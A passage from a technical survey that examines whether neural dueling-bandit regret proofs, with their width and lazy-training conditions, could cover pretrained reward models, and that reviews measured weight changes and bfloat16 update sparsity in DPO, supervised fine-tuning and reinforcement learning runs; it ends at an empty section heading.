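Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the gap in a footnote. They write that their width requirement is unlikely to be tight, so they chose networks that are relatively large but smaller than the theory suggests.

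The network of width 20 is too small even to guarantee that the weight vector θ* at the centre of the proof exists. It has 420 weights, while the learner meets 40,000 arms, four in each of 10,000 rounds. A linear model with 420 adjustable numbers cannot match arbitrary rewards on 40,000 different arms. The algorithm still had much lower regret than the linear methods on the rewards tested, but the theorem does not explain why.

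The experiments also depart from the analysed algorithm. Verma and colleagues compute the uncertainty bonus from the gradients at the current weights, and recompute those gradients for all past pairs in every round, while the proof uses the gradients at the initial weights. Bae and Lee make the same substitution. In a lazy network the two sets of gradients would be nearly the same, so recomputing them would make little difference.

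### Whether a narrower network could be enough

None of the papers claims that these conditions are necessary. The lemmas' conclusions might still hold for a network of width 4,096, even though it misses the conditions by 70 orders of magnitude.

Counting gradient entries gives a lower limit on the width needed for the step that fits the reward. A linear expansion that can match any rewards on all T·K arms must have at least T·K distinct gradient entries. For the worked model, T·K is 120,000 if each comparison offers two new responses. Because the initialization has duplicated halves, each of the model's 30 square weight matrices has (m/2)² distinct gradient entries, so a width of about 130 meets the minimum. A width of 4,096 provides about 126 million, roughly a thousand times the minimum. Having enough entries does not guarantee that the gradients are independent, so the width at which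 this step starts to work lies somewhere between 130 and the 7 × 10³⁰ of the published condition with λ₀ = 1.

Some of the required width comes from how little error the proofs allow. Verma and colleagues keep the total linearization error in the regret below 1. Since the regret bound grows at least as fast as √T, a total error of √T would not change its order. Allowing that much lowers the width condition for this error from T¹⁰ to T⁷. The condition for the error bars stays at T¹⁰L²¹, because an error there is multiplied by √(T·d̃) when the regret is added up. A developer who would accept any sublinear regret, however slowly the average loss falls, can also relax the error-bar condition to T⁷·d̃³. With an effective dimension of 10, the worked model then needs a width of about 2 × 10⁶⁷ before logarithms.

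A larger saving comes from replacing the ReLU units. Smooth units have none of the abrupt gradient changes behind the exponent 4/3 in the linear-output lemma, and Taylor's theorem bounds their error by the square of the distance. Consider a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = √m · Σ wᵢ·s(vᵢ·x)

where s is a smooth function such as the hyperbolic tangent, whose slope never exceeds 1, and x has length 1. The matrix of second derivatives splits into one block per hidden unit, and each block has a size of at most about √m. The linearization error within a distance τ is therefore at most about ½·√m·τ². Inserting the radius gives

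ε ≤ 2T/(λ·√m)

This error falls with the square root of the width instead of the sixth root. Requiring it to be below 1/T gives m ≥ 4T⁴/λ², and the error-bar condition also becomes order T⁴. For 60,000 comparisons, the required width is about 5 × 10¹⁹, about 33 orders of magnitude below the ReLU figure for a network of the same depth. A width of 4,096 would be enough for five comparisons. The calculation does not extend directly to deep networks, where the second derivatives also depend on the depth.

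Recent work on this family of algorithms has improved the regret bound more than the width requirement. The bound of Verma and colleagues contains a factor 1/κ, where κ is the smallest slope of σ. Bae and Lee weight each observation by how uncertain its outcome was, instead of assuming the worst case throughout. This reduces the factor to 1/√κ, which is about three times smaller when κ is 0.105. A refined algorithm replaces κ in the leading term with the average slope at the best arms. Bae and Lee note that their method carries over to dueling bandits. But their proof still relies on the same linearity lemmas, and its linearization error still falls only as m^(−1/6).

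Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback*, extend the setting to comparisons that arrive late or never. Their neural algorithm uses the same network and initialization, and they claim it has sublinear regret. But their printed training loss does not divide the comparison term by m. Without the factor 1/m, the radius would be of order √(T/λ) at every width, and the linearization bound would grow with width as √m. The omission is probably a misprint, since their uncertainty matrix contains 1/m. Restoring the factor brings back the usual dependence on width.

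Their correction for missing feedback raises a separate difficulty. Wang and colleagues multiply the label of each comparison that arrives by 1/ρ, where ρ is the probability of arrival. If ρ is 0.8 and the first response won, the loss for that comparison is

−1.25·log σ(z) + 0.25·log σ(−z)

where z is the score gap. At a gap of 10 this is about −2.5, and it keeps falling as the gap grows. The derivation of the radius starts from a comparison loss that is never negative, so with this loss it needs a different argument.

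### Raising the penalty instead of the width

The penalty λ appears in the denominator of almost every condition, so a developer could try to compensate for a narrow network by penalizing movement more strongly. But a stronger penalty worsens the regret bound through the term B·√(λ/κ)·√(T·d̃), which reflects the bias from pulling the weights back towards a network that outputs zero. Zhou and colleagues have a corresponding term in √λ.

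If λ = T, this term grows linearly with T. The effective dimension d̃ shrinks as λ rises, because a strong penalty suppresses the weaker directions of the kernel, but not enough to keep the regret bound sublinear. With two arms per round and λ = T, d̃ is close to κ times the average squared difference between the gradients of the two arms, divided by m. As long as the responses in a typical pair remain distinguishable, this is a positive constant, so the bound on the average loss per round no longer tends to zero.

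The next table shows the tradeoff for the worked model. It uses the full regret bound of Verma and colleagues with B = 1, a failure probability of 5%, and squared gradient differences of at most m. The effective dimension is 10 in the first two rows and the largest value these assumptions allow in the other two. Since rewards lie between −1 and 1, total regret over 60,000 rounds cannot exceed 120,000.

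| Penalty λ | Width from T¹⁰L¹⁸/λ⁴ | Largest score the radius permits | Regret bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 × 10⁷⁴ | 2,800 | 69,000 |
| 100 | 7 × 10⁶⁶ | 280 | 115,000 |
| 60,000 | 6 × 10⁵⁵ | 11 | 131,000 |
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 4,096, logarithms included | 0.0000015 | 127,000 |

A penalty of 100 reduces the required width by eight orders of magnitude and brings the regret bound close to the largest possible regret. At λ = T, the bound exceeds that maximum and is therefore uninformative, while the required width is still about 10⁵⁶. The printed condition, T¹⁴L¹⁸/λ⁸, gives the same width here because both versions reduce to T⁶L¹⁸.

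The last row shows the penalty at which a network of width 4,096 satisfies the condition. At that penalty the weights can hardly move, and by the linear expansion every score stays within about two millionths of zero. Such a network is in the lazy regime, but it has learned almost nothing about which responses people prefer. Raising the penalty also doesn't help with the condition for fitting the reward, T⁴K⁴L⁶/λ₀⁴, because that condition doesn't contain λ.

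A more moderate choice is to let the penalty grow with the effective dimension. Bae and Lee set λ in each round from the gradients of the arms chosen so far, and keep regret of order √T if d̃ stays small. Their norm parameter S is a bound on the reward, similar to B. With S = 1, the main part of their formula for λ after 60,000 rounds is about 1,700 times a quantity that is at most d̃. If that quantity were 10, λ would be about 17,000. Substituting this λ into T¹⁰L¹⁸/λ⁴ would reduce the width by 17 orders of magnitude, to about 10⁵⁸. Their error bound does not include this reduction, because it uses the smallest penalty of the run. In their experiments, they fixed λ at the best of five values between 0.01 and 100.

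## A random start in the proofs, a pretrained start in practice

The linearity lemmas behind the width conditions apply to networks initialized with random Gaussian weights. A reward model starts from a language model's pretrained weights, so the lemmas would not cover it even at a width of 10⁷⁵. Common practice also departs from most of the proofs' other assumptions about initialization and training.

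| Premise in the proofs | What it is for | Reward-model practice |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian initial weights | Linearity lemmas, known limit of the tangent kernel | Pretrained weights under a new scalar head |
| Output of zero on every input at the start | Small starting loss | Depends on how the developer sets the head |
| Smallest kernel eigenvalue λ₀ above zero | Existence of weights θ* that fit the reward | Fails if a response appears twice |
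| Penalty towards the initial weights | Radius and error bars | Absent from the standard loss |
| Retraining from θ₀ on all past comparisons in every round | Error bars that hold in every round | One pass over a fixed dataset |
| Gradient descent to a minimum | Zero gradient at the trained weights | AdamW, stopped after one pass |

Some of these departures are easy to repair. A developer can make the initial output exactly zero by subtracting the score of a frozen copy of the starting model. Retraining every round would take a lot of compute, since going through every past comparison once in each of 60,000 rounds amounts to 30,000 passes over the full dataset. In their experiments, Verma and colleagues retrain only every 20 rounds, with 50 gradient steps each time. For a fixed dataset, though, only the last training run matters to the error bound.

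Stopping early matters more to Verma and colleagues' proof than the choice of optimizer. The proof does not depend on how training reached the final weights, so Adam would work as well as gradient descent if it reached a point with zero gradient. A single pass over the data does not guarantee this. Zhou and colleagues' proof argues step by step, so it would need rewriting for Adam.

### Near-duplicate responses

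The kernel matrix has one row for every response on offer in every round. Take two responses that each have a kernel value of a with themselves and b with each other. Their two-by-two block has eigenvalues a + b and a − b, and the smallest eigenvalue of the whole matrix cannot be larger than the smallest eigenvalue of any such block. Hence

λ₀ ≤ a − b

After scaling by the width, a − b is half the squared distance between the two responses' gradients. If the responses are identical, a − b is zero, and no finite width satisfies a condition that contains 1/λ₀⁴. Ordinary preference data contains such repeats. For example, if people rank four responses and a developer splits each ranking into six pairs, every response appears three times. A proof could avoid the problem by counting each distinct response once.

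Near-duplicates are harder to remove. For the networks in these proofs, two inputs of length 1 separated by a small angle ψ (in radians) have

a − b ≈ L(L − 1)·ψ / (4π)

which follows from expanding the kernel formula of Zhou and colleagues for small angles. At 32 layers this is about 79ψ. If the two closest responses are 0.001 radians apart, λ₀ is at most 0.079, and the width needed for fitting the reward in the worked model rises from 7 × 10³⁰ (at λ₀ = 1) to about 2 × 10³⁵. At 0.00001 radians it is about 2 × 10⁴³. These are lower limits, because λ₀ also falls when the gradient of one response is nearly a combination of many others, which becomes likelier as the dataset grows.

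Near-duplicates can also worsen the regret bound. If two close responses differ in reward by Δ, the constant B, which measures the size of the reward function, must be at least Δ/√(a − b). For example, two solutions to a math problem might differ by only one digit in the answer but by 1 in reward. B must then be at least 3.6 if the solutions are 0.001 radians apart, and at least 36 if they are 0.00001 radians apart.

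Measured kernels of pretrained networks also have very small eigenvalues. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, computed the kernel for CB, a language-understanding dataset with 250 training examples and three labels. They report a rank of 210 for a matrix with roughly 700 rows, so most of its eigenvalues are zero to numerical precision. These eigenvalues are probably tiny rather than exactly zero, because one of the two components summed to form the kernel has a reported rank of 608, and adding the other cannot lower the true rank. The reported rank of 210 must therefore depend on a cut-off.

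A proof for pretrained weights could start from the empirical kernel, without comparing it to an infinite-width limit, and so drop the factor 1/λ₀⁴. It would then need another argument that the network stays close to linear.

### A theory for pretrained weights

Malladi and colleagues propose one. They let the width n grow without limit for the whole process, pretraining included, and ask when fine-tuning has both properties of lazy training, a combination they call kernel behaviour. In their formal definition, two quantities must vanish as n grows:

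- the gap between the change in output at a step and its first-order prediction, divided by the largest loss derivative at the start of fine-tuning
- the squared change in the gradient for each weight matrix, divided by the largest squared gradient at the start

The loss derivative χ is the derivative of the loss on an example with respect to the network's output. Dividing by χ prevents a change from counting as linear merely because it is small. Malladi and colleagues call a task natural if, before any fine-tuning, χ tends to zero on every example as the pretrained network widens, so that an infinitely wide model would already solve the task. They prove that fine-tuning on a natural task shows kernel behaviour if the network's output stays bounded and can still change. The proof also requires that the network's computation can be expressed in Tensor Programs, a formalism for infinite-width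 limits that covers transformers.

The paper illustrates the argument with a three-layer linear network, f(x) = vᵀWUx, in which v stays fixed. One gradient step changes W and U by amounts proportional to χ. The linear expansion captures the two resulting output terms proportional to χ but misses a third, proportional to χ², that comes from the product of the two changes. This third term is about as large as the others during pretraining, when χ is of order 1, but negligible on a natural task, where χ is much smaller.

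This result covers only a fixed number of steps that each change the output by an amount of order χ, so it describes a model that has almost nothing left to learn. If χ does not vanish and the network learned features in pretraining, Malladi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning at the same learning rate will not show kernel behaviour. Reward-model recipes use very low learning rates, which make each step more nearly linear, but the steps together still have to change the score gaps by an amount of order 1.

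### A kernel for Adam

The tangent kernel describes gradient descent. Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Early in training, at a small learning rate, the gradients in both averages come from nearly the same weights, so each weight moves by about the learning rate in the direction given by the sign of its gradient. Malladi and colleagues prove that if such training shows kernel behaviour, the matching kernel is

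K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · sign( ∇f(x′; θ₀) )

Swapping x and x′ changes this kernel's value, but the error bars in the bandit proofs rest on a symmetric matrix of gradient products, so a theorist could not simply substitute this kernel. The description also applies only to the early stage. Malladi and colleagues cite a result by Littwin and Yang that no kernel describes Adam in general when batches are large. The theory doesn't specify how many steps the early stage lasts, so a reward-model run of 234 to 938 steps may or may not fall within it.

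In their experiments, plain gradient descent and Adam differed by at most 4 percentage points when the task came with a prompt. The gap could be larger with a newly added output head. With 64 examples per class on MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, Adam reached 58.0% and gradient descent 50.0%.

### Fourteen language tasks

Malladi and colleagues tested the theory on RoBERTa-base, a masked language model (one trained to fill in missing words) with 125 million weights and a width of 768. They used eight tasks on single sentences, such as classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and six on pairs of sentences. Each task had five small training sets with 16 or 64 examples per class. They turned each task into a fill-in-the-blank problem. For a film review, the prompt adds "It was" and a blank, and the answer depends on whether the model gives "great" or "terrible" the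 higher probability.

They applied three tests, with thresholds they chose by hand. A task passes the kernel test if a classifier built only from the pretrained network's gradients reaches at least 90% of the fine-tuned accuracy. It passes the linear-output test if the first-order expansion, evaluated at the fine-tuned weights, recovers at least half of the improvement over the pretrained model. It passes the fixed-gradients test if the kernel's entries change by a relative average of less than 2 during training.

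The kernel classifier consistently passed on 12 of the 14 tasks, and 8 tasks showed kernel behaviour. The table gives accuracies for six tasks with Adam and 64 examples per class. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Task | Pretrained | Linear expansion | Fine-tuned | Share of the gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 79.0 | 88.6 | 89.3 | 93% |
| MR (sentiment) | 71.9 | 85.0 | 86.0 | 93% |
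| SST-5 (sentiment, five grades) | 32.6 | 42.9 | 48.5 | 65% |
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question) | 51.2 | 60.4 | 74.2 | 40% |
| MNLI (entailment) | 48.1 | 55.1 | 67.9 | 35% |
| SNLI (entailment) | 49.8 | 56.9 | 76.9 | 26% |

Besides QNLI, MNLI and SNLI, the tasks that consistently failed were TREC, which sorts questions by type, and MPQA, which classifies the polarity of short phrases. On TREC with 16 examples per class, gradient descent reached 80.3% and the kernel classifier reached 56.0%. AG News, a topic-classification task, passed the kernel test but did not show kernel behaviour with Adam. Malladi and colleagues suggest that the best learning rate for AG News was too high.

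They attribute most of the failures to poor prompts. The TREC prompt is only a colon, and the word "Maybe" between two sentences in MNLI is often ungrammatical. A test on the sentiment prompts supports this explanation. When their natural wording was removed, fine-tuning on SST-2 with 16 examples per class still reached 88.1%, but the kernel classifier dropped from 88.3% to 78.3%. The entailment tasks fit the explanation less well. The pretrained model scored far above chance on MNLI and SNLI, where the kernel failed, but close to chance on RTE, where the kernel succeeded. Scoring a response against its prompt is probably more like these sentence-pair tasks than like judging the sentiment of a review.

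The thresholds are also far too loose for the bandit proofs. A kernel would pass as fixed even if all its entries had doubled. With gradient descent, the average kernel change was 14% on MR with 16 examples per class and 66% on SST-2 with 64 per class. A task can also pass the linear-output test when half of its accuracy gain comes from departures from linearity.

The naturalness condition itself has little direct support. As a simple check, Malladi and colleagues compared the average loss derivative of RoBERTa-base with that of RoBERTa-large, which has a width of 1,024. Across nine tasks, the derivative was lower in the larger model on four, the same on two and higher on three. The largest drop was from 0.32 to 0.25. The larger model is also deeper, so the comparison does not isolate width, and it is only a third wider, which is a small increase for testing a condition about the infinite-width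 limit.

### The scalar head

In a remark that bears directly on reward models, Malladi and colleagues point out in the same paper that a task solved through a randomly initialized head cannot be natural. The head's initial outputs are random however good the pretrained model is, so the loss derivative at the start of fine-tuning does not vanish, even for an infinitely wide pretrained network.

Their argument is about classification heads, but it also applies to a scalar head. For the Bradley-Terry loss, the magnitude of the derivative with respect to the score gap z is 1 − σ(z), the probability the reward model gives the wrong outcome. A random head ranks about half of the pairs wrongly, and for each of those the magnitude is above one half. Pretraining the language model for longer or making it wider does not change this.

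Setting the head to zero, or subtracting the score of a frozen copy, makes every score gap zero and every derivative exactly one half. The zero output that the bandit proofs assume is therefore incompatible with the condition from which Malladi and colleagues derive laziness. That condition requires a model that is already nearly right, whereas the bandit proofs rely on random weights and extreme width.

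Linear probing, which fits the head first with the language model frozen, lowers the average derivative, but for preference data it cannot bring the derivative to zero on every comparison. If true rewards lie between −1 and 1, as the bandit proofs assume, no response is preferred with probability above σ(2), or 0.88. Even a head that reproduced the true rewards exactly would leave a derivative of at least 0.12 on every comparison, and up to 0.88 when the annotator preferred the worse response. These derivatives cancel on average, which could help when batches are large, but the theorem requires each one to vanish. The same limit applies to a reward model that uses a prompt and reads its score from the language model's original output layer.

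Whenever Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned with a new head instead of a prompt, they started from the linear-probing solution. The kernel classifier still fell short of fine-tuning on harder tasks. On MNLI with 512 examples per class, gradient descent with a new head reached 77.8% and the kernel 57.6%. With a prompt, the figures were 78.4% and 67.4%. On AG News, the kernel with a fitted head came within a percentage point of fine-tuning.

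On MNLI with a fitted head, the gap between the kernel and fine-tuning grew with more data, from 0.3 points at 16 examples per class to 7.4 at 64 and 20.2 at 512. On SST-2 it shrank from 17.4 points to 7.9 and then 5.5. The 20-point shortfall on MNLI is strong evidence that training there was not lazy, though a kernel that matched fine-tuning would not prove that training was lazy.

### How the size of the head changes training

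Linear probing changes the size of the head as well as its direction, and Tomihari and Sato show that the size affects how much the rest of the network changes. Write the score as v·φ(x) plus a constant, where φ(x) is the hidden state of the last token and v is the head. The tangent kernel then splits into two parts:

K(x, x′) = ( φ(x)·φ(x′) + 1 ) + vᵀ Θ(x, x′) v

where Θ is the tangent kernel of the hidden state. The first part comes from training the head and the second from training the language model below it. Doubling v quadruples the second part, but it only doubles the rate at which a gradient step moves the hidden states. With a large head, training can therefore change the scores as much as it needs to while the hidden states move less.

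Linear probing raised the norm of the head from 0.78 to 31.0 on RTE and from 0.95 to 24.8 on CB. If a scalar head of norm 0.78 stays fixed, the hidden state must move by at least 1.3 to change the score by 1. At a norm of 31.0, a movement of 0.03 is enough. The norm grows because the cross-entropy loss, like the Bradley-Terry loss, keeps falling as outputs get larger once most examples are classified correctly.

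Tomihari and Sato used RoBERTa-base on 13 classification datasets. On RTE, training with low-rank adapters moved the hidden states by 10.6 on average, and by 4.6 when linear probing came first. They also rescaled the head before fine-tuning, which separates its size from its accuracy. A larger head almost always led to smaller changes in the hidden states.

A scaling estimate for smooth networks suggests that a large head also makes training lazier. If the head has norm c, the hidden states need to move by only about 1/c to change the score by a fixed amount. Their departure from linearity is then of order 1/c², and the head multiplies it by c, so the error in the score is of order 1/c. Tomihari and Sato assume the kernel approximation and model fine-tuning as a single epoch of gradient descent, so their analysis cannot establish that the approximation holds.

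Enlarging the head makes the predicted probabilities less accurate. After linear probing and fine-tuning on RTE, predicted and actual probabilities differed by 21.7 percentage points on average. Dividing all outputs by a constant chosen on held-out data reduced this to 5.5. This division does not change how a reward model ranks responses, but Verma and colleagues' error bound applies to the size of reward differences, so a score on the wrong scale would violate it.

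The same decomposition shows why starting the head at zero is a poor way to get lazy training. At v = 0 the second part of the kernel disappears, and the linear expansion around the start is a linear model on frozen hidden states. The first gradient step can move only the head. After that, the gradients for the language model grow from zero, so their change cannot be small relative to their initial values. The expansion stays accurate only if training the language model along with the head gives almost the same result as training the head alone.

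### Evidence on larger models

Malladi and colleagues ran their experiments in 2022 and 2023, and Tomihari and Sato ran theirs in 2024. Both groups used a masked language model, while current recipes build reward models from decoders, which predict the next token. An 8-billion-weight decoder has 64 times as many weights as RoBERTa-base. Malladi and colleagues say their theory also covers decoders, but they tested only masked models because these were known to perform better after fine-tuning.

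More recently, *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) adds a regularization term that makes fine-tuning approximately linear, then uses the tangent kernel to predict how well different fine-tuning choices will perform. It cites the results of Malladi and colleagues as confirmation that linearity does not always appear without such a term. Fine-tuning with this term is closer to the bandit proofs than to standard reward-model training.

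Storage is one obstacle to repeating the 14-task study on a reward model. The gradient of one score in an 8-billion-weight model takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so storing the gradients for both responses in each of 60,000 comparisons would take about 1.9 petabytes. Malladi and colleagues say they kept to small datasets and a single model partly because the kernel requires so much computation.

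## How much weights change in fine-tuning

Measuring how far weights move requires only a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before training and one from after, so it takes far less compute than calculating a kernel. Researchers have measured weight movement in supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. There appears to be no published measurement for a reward model, so an estimate has to rely on the training recipe and on measurements from closely related kinds of training.

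### Ways to measure the change

Papers on fine-tuning use four main measures:

- Absolute distance is the Euclidean length of the update, ‖θ − θ₀‖, which is what the proofs bound.
- Relative Frobenius change is the norm of a matrix's update divided by the norm of the original matrix. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
- Relative spectral change compares the largest singular value of the update with that of the original matrix. The largest singular value is the most by which a matrix can stretch an input of length 1.
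- The share of entries altered counts how many individual weights differ, usually beyond some tolerance.

Measures of weight change can disagree widely. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of random entries with standard deviation 0.02 has a Frobenius norm of about 82 and a largest singular value of about 2.56. An update with 1% of the matrix's Frobenius norm has a Frobenius norm of about 0.82, but it can take very different forms.

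| Update of norm 0.82 | Frobenius change | Spectral change | Entries altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in every entry | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Everything in one singular direction | 1% | 32% | 100% |
| A single entry | 1% | 32% | 0.000006% |

A typical singular value of this matrix is 1.28. Concentrating the whole update in one direction with that value raises it to 2.1, an increase of 64%. On random inputs, this update and the noise both change the layer's output by about 1%, because the Frobenius norm averages over all input directions. For an input along the altered direction, the update changes the output by 64%.

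Real updates lie between these extremes. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) measured them on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a language model with half a billion weights. On average, the strongest direction held 4.2% of the squared norm of a supervised fine-tuning update, compared with 0.6% for random noise and 2.2% for the pretrained matrices. By these averages, an update with 1% of a pretrained matrix's Frobenius norm would have about 1.4% of its spectral norm.

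A figure for the whole network can also hide a large change in a small layer. The norm of a scalar head with 4,096 weights could double from 1 to 2 without visibly affecting the relative change of a model with eight billion weights.

### An estimate from the training recipe

Adam moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so the recipe limits the movement. Suppose the worked reward model trains for one pass in batches of 64, with a learning rate that falls linearly from 10⁻⁵ to zero. This takes 938 steps. If a weight moves in the same direction every time, it travels

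10⁻⁵ × 938 / 2 ≈ 0.0047

or 23% of a typical weight of 0.02. If the direction is random at each step, the squared movements add up instead, and the typical distance is

10⁻⁵ × √(938/3) ≈ 0.00018

or 0.9% of a typical weight.

Adam's individual steps are often smaller than the learning rate, as *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) reports for robot-control models. Smaller steps need not lower the second figure. Adam averages the gradient over roughly the last ten steps, so random gradients partly cancel and each step shrinks to about a quarter of the learning rate. But neighbouring steps share most of the same gradients, so they tend to point the same way, which offsets the smaller step size over a long run.

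The next table replaces these inputs with the published reward-model recipes described earlier. All its figures are calculations that assume 60,000 comparisons, eight billion weights of typical size 0.02 and, for the published recipes, a constant learning rate.

| Recipe | Steps | Change if all steps agree | Change if signs are random | Distance if signs are random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above, 10⁻⁵ falling to zero | 938 | 23% | 0.9% | 16 |
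| *Nemotron-Cascade*, 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 234 | 2.3% | 0.15% | 2.7 |
| *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice*, lowest rate, 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 938 | 2.3% | 0.08% | 1.4 |
| The same, highest rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 938 | 23% | 0.8% | 14 |

Eight billion weights of size 0.02 have a norm of about 1,800, and the proofs' radius of 7.7 at λ = 1 is 0.43% of that. With random signs, the *Nemotron-Cascade* recipe would keep the weights inside the radius, while the two recipes with higher learning rates would move them about twice the radius. Every recipe stays below the 1.5% that the radius allows the worked model, but that percentage is relative to the much smaller norm of the random start.

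### How well the estimate matches measured runs

In *What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026), the runs most similar to reward-model training use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry loss, but a response's score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained model to its probability under the starting model. Every score gap is therefore zero at the start, as in the bandit proofs.

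On Qwen2.5-7B, 600 steps of DPO at a constant learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ changed the weights by 0.55%. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example responses, changed them by 0.60% with the same settings. The estimated change is 0.61% if the updates have random signs and 15% if they all point in the same direction.

The growth over time also fits steps with random signs. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, the relative change under DPO rose from 0.19% after 250 steps to 1.1% after 10,000, a factor of about 6 (close to √40) for 40 times as many steps. In the 600-step runs, letting the learning rate fall linearly to zero reduced the final change from 0.29% to 0.17%. This matches the reduction by a factor of √3 expected if the signs were random. If each weight's steps all had the same sign, the change would have halved to 0.145%.

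The size of the starting weights is harder to guess. The same short DPO recipe changed OLMo-2-1B by 0.14%, a quarter of the estimate, probably because its weights are larger than 0.02. One short run can correct for this. Scaling the 0.14% to the published DPO recipe for OLMo-2-1B (2,955 steps at a peak learning rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, with a linear rise and fall) predicts a change of 0.090%. Shiromani ran that recipe twice and measured 0.086% and 0.085%.

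Weight updates can cancel each other more than they would if their signs were random. *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) compares how far one layer moved during pretraining with the distance expected from random signs, which is the learning rate times the square root of the number of steps. The layer moved 0.51 to 0.67 times this distance over 1,000 steps, and only 0.30 times this distance over the longest stretches late in training.

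If a reward model behaves like Qwen2.5-7B under DPO, the *Nemotron-Cascade* recipe would change its weights by about 0.14%, and the highest learning rate in the table would change them by about 0.7%. If it behaves like OLMo-2-1B, both changes would be about a quarter as large. Reward modeling and DPO use nearly the same loss, but a reward model has a new head and receives its training signal only at the last token, so its gradients could be more or less consistent from step to step than DPO's.

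### What released models show

Shiromani also compared released checkpoints with the checkpoints they started from. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answer, for instance to a math problem, so no reward model is needed. The last column counts weights whose stored values are identical in both checkpoints.

| Model | Training stage | Relative change | Weights stored unchanged |
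|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning | 16.2% | 1% |
| Olmo-3-7B Instruct | DPO | 0.088% | 67% |
| Olmo-3-7B Instruct | RLVR | 0.108% | 61% |
| Tülu-3-8B | DPO | 0.084% | 76% |
| Tülu-3-8B | RLVR | 0.071% | 79% |
| Zephyr-7B | DPO | 0.140% | 26% |
| OLMo-2-1B | DPO | 0.085% | 48% |
| OLMo-2-1B | RLVR | 0.053% | 60% |

Supervised fine-tuning moved Olmo-3 more than a hundred times as far as DPO did, but the two methods moved Qwen2.5-7B about equally far with the same learning rate and number of steps. The gap in the released Olmo-3 models therefore probably comes more from learning rates and training length than from the type of loss. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports far smaller changes from reinforcement learning, 0.001% for a fully trained model with 14 billion weights and about 0.00015% for a model with 32 billion weights trained through low-rank adapters.

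A change of 0.08% in the weights can affect a model's outputs far more than its length suggests. For each released update, Shiromani computed, to leading order, how strongly it changes the model's next-word probabilities, and compared this with random updates of the same length. Tülu-3's DPO update scored 22,570 times as high as a random update. Because the measure is quadratic in the change to the outputs, this means the update moved them about 150 times as far. Olmo-3's supervised fine-tuning update scored only about 5 times as high as a random one.

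### Sparse updates and rounding

Researchers first took the large shares of unchanged weights to be a property of reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released checkpoints and found that 68.5% to 96% of weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning (in which the paper includes DPO), but only 6% to 15% did after supervised fine-tuning. The paper counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 10⁻⁵.

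Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated a DPO run while training only the weights that had changed the first time. In the resulting model, 94% of weights were within 10⁻⁵ of those from the full run, and it scored as well or better on every test. They attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text that the model is already likely to produce.

Much of it comes from number formats. Developers usually release weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only eight significant bits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.00012 apart, so a stored weight changes only when its updates add up to more than 0.00006. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, that takes at least 60 steps in the same direction.

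Training code often keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, in which small steps can accumulate. In Shiromani's repeat of the OLMo-2-1B recipe, 48% of the weights matched their starting values after rounding to bfloat16, the same share as in the released model. In Shiromani's other runs with 32-bit weights, almost every weight changed, apart from entries for unused vocabulary in the 7B model.

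Some training code stores the weights only in bfloat16, so small updates are permanently lost to rounding. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, no weight above about 0.004 in magnitude can change, according to *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*. Shiromani found that training Qwen2.5-0.5B this way with DPO, at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, froze 91% of the weights and cut the relative weight change from 0.29% to 0.06%. Altaf made the same mistake in a first round of experiments and found that 77% to 98% of the weights had never changed.

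Rounding also explains why sparsity varies with the length of training. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) reports that only 0.4% to 0.5% of the bfloat16 weights changed at each step of a run with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. More of the underlying weights cross a rounding boundary as training continues, and *Sparsity Curse* (2026) finds that sparsity falls over the course of reinforcement learning. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) uses a test designed for bfloat16 and still finds that 36% to 92% of weights are unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. The low learning rates of reinforcement learning could account for much of that difference. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) cites a finding that the sparsity disappears when training uses 32-bit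 numbers throughout.

The same calculation applies to reward models. If the signs of the updates are random, the *Nemotron-Cascade* recipe moves a weight by about 0.00003, so about 95% of weights near 0.02 would look unchanged in a bfloat16 release. With a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for 938 steps, only about 31% would. The share of changed weights in a reward model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the learning rate and number formats.

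Training can nevertheless succeed when only a small fraction of the weights change. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on math problems achieved 96% of the gain from training all weights when only a chosen 1% could change, and about 74% when a random 5% could. Neither result shows that the output is linear in the weights that changed.

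### Straight paths in reinforcement learning

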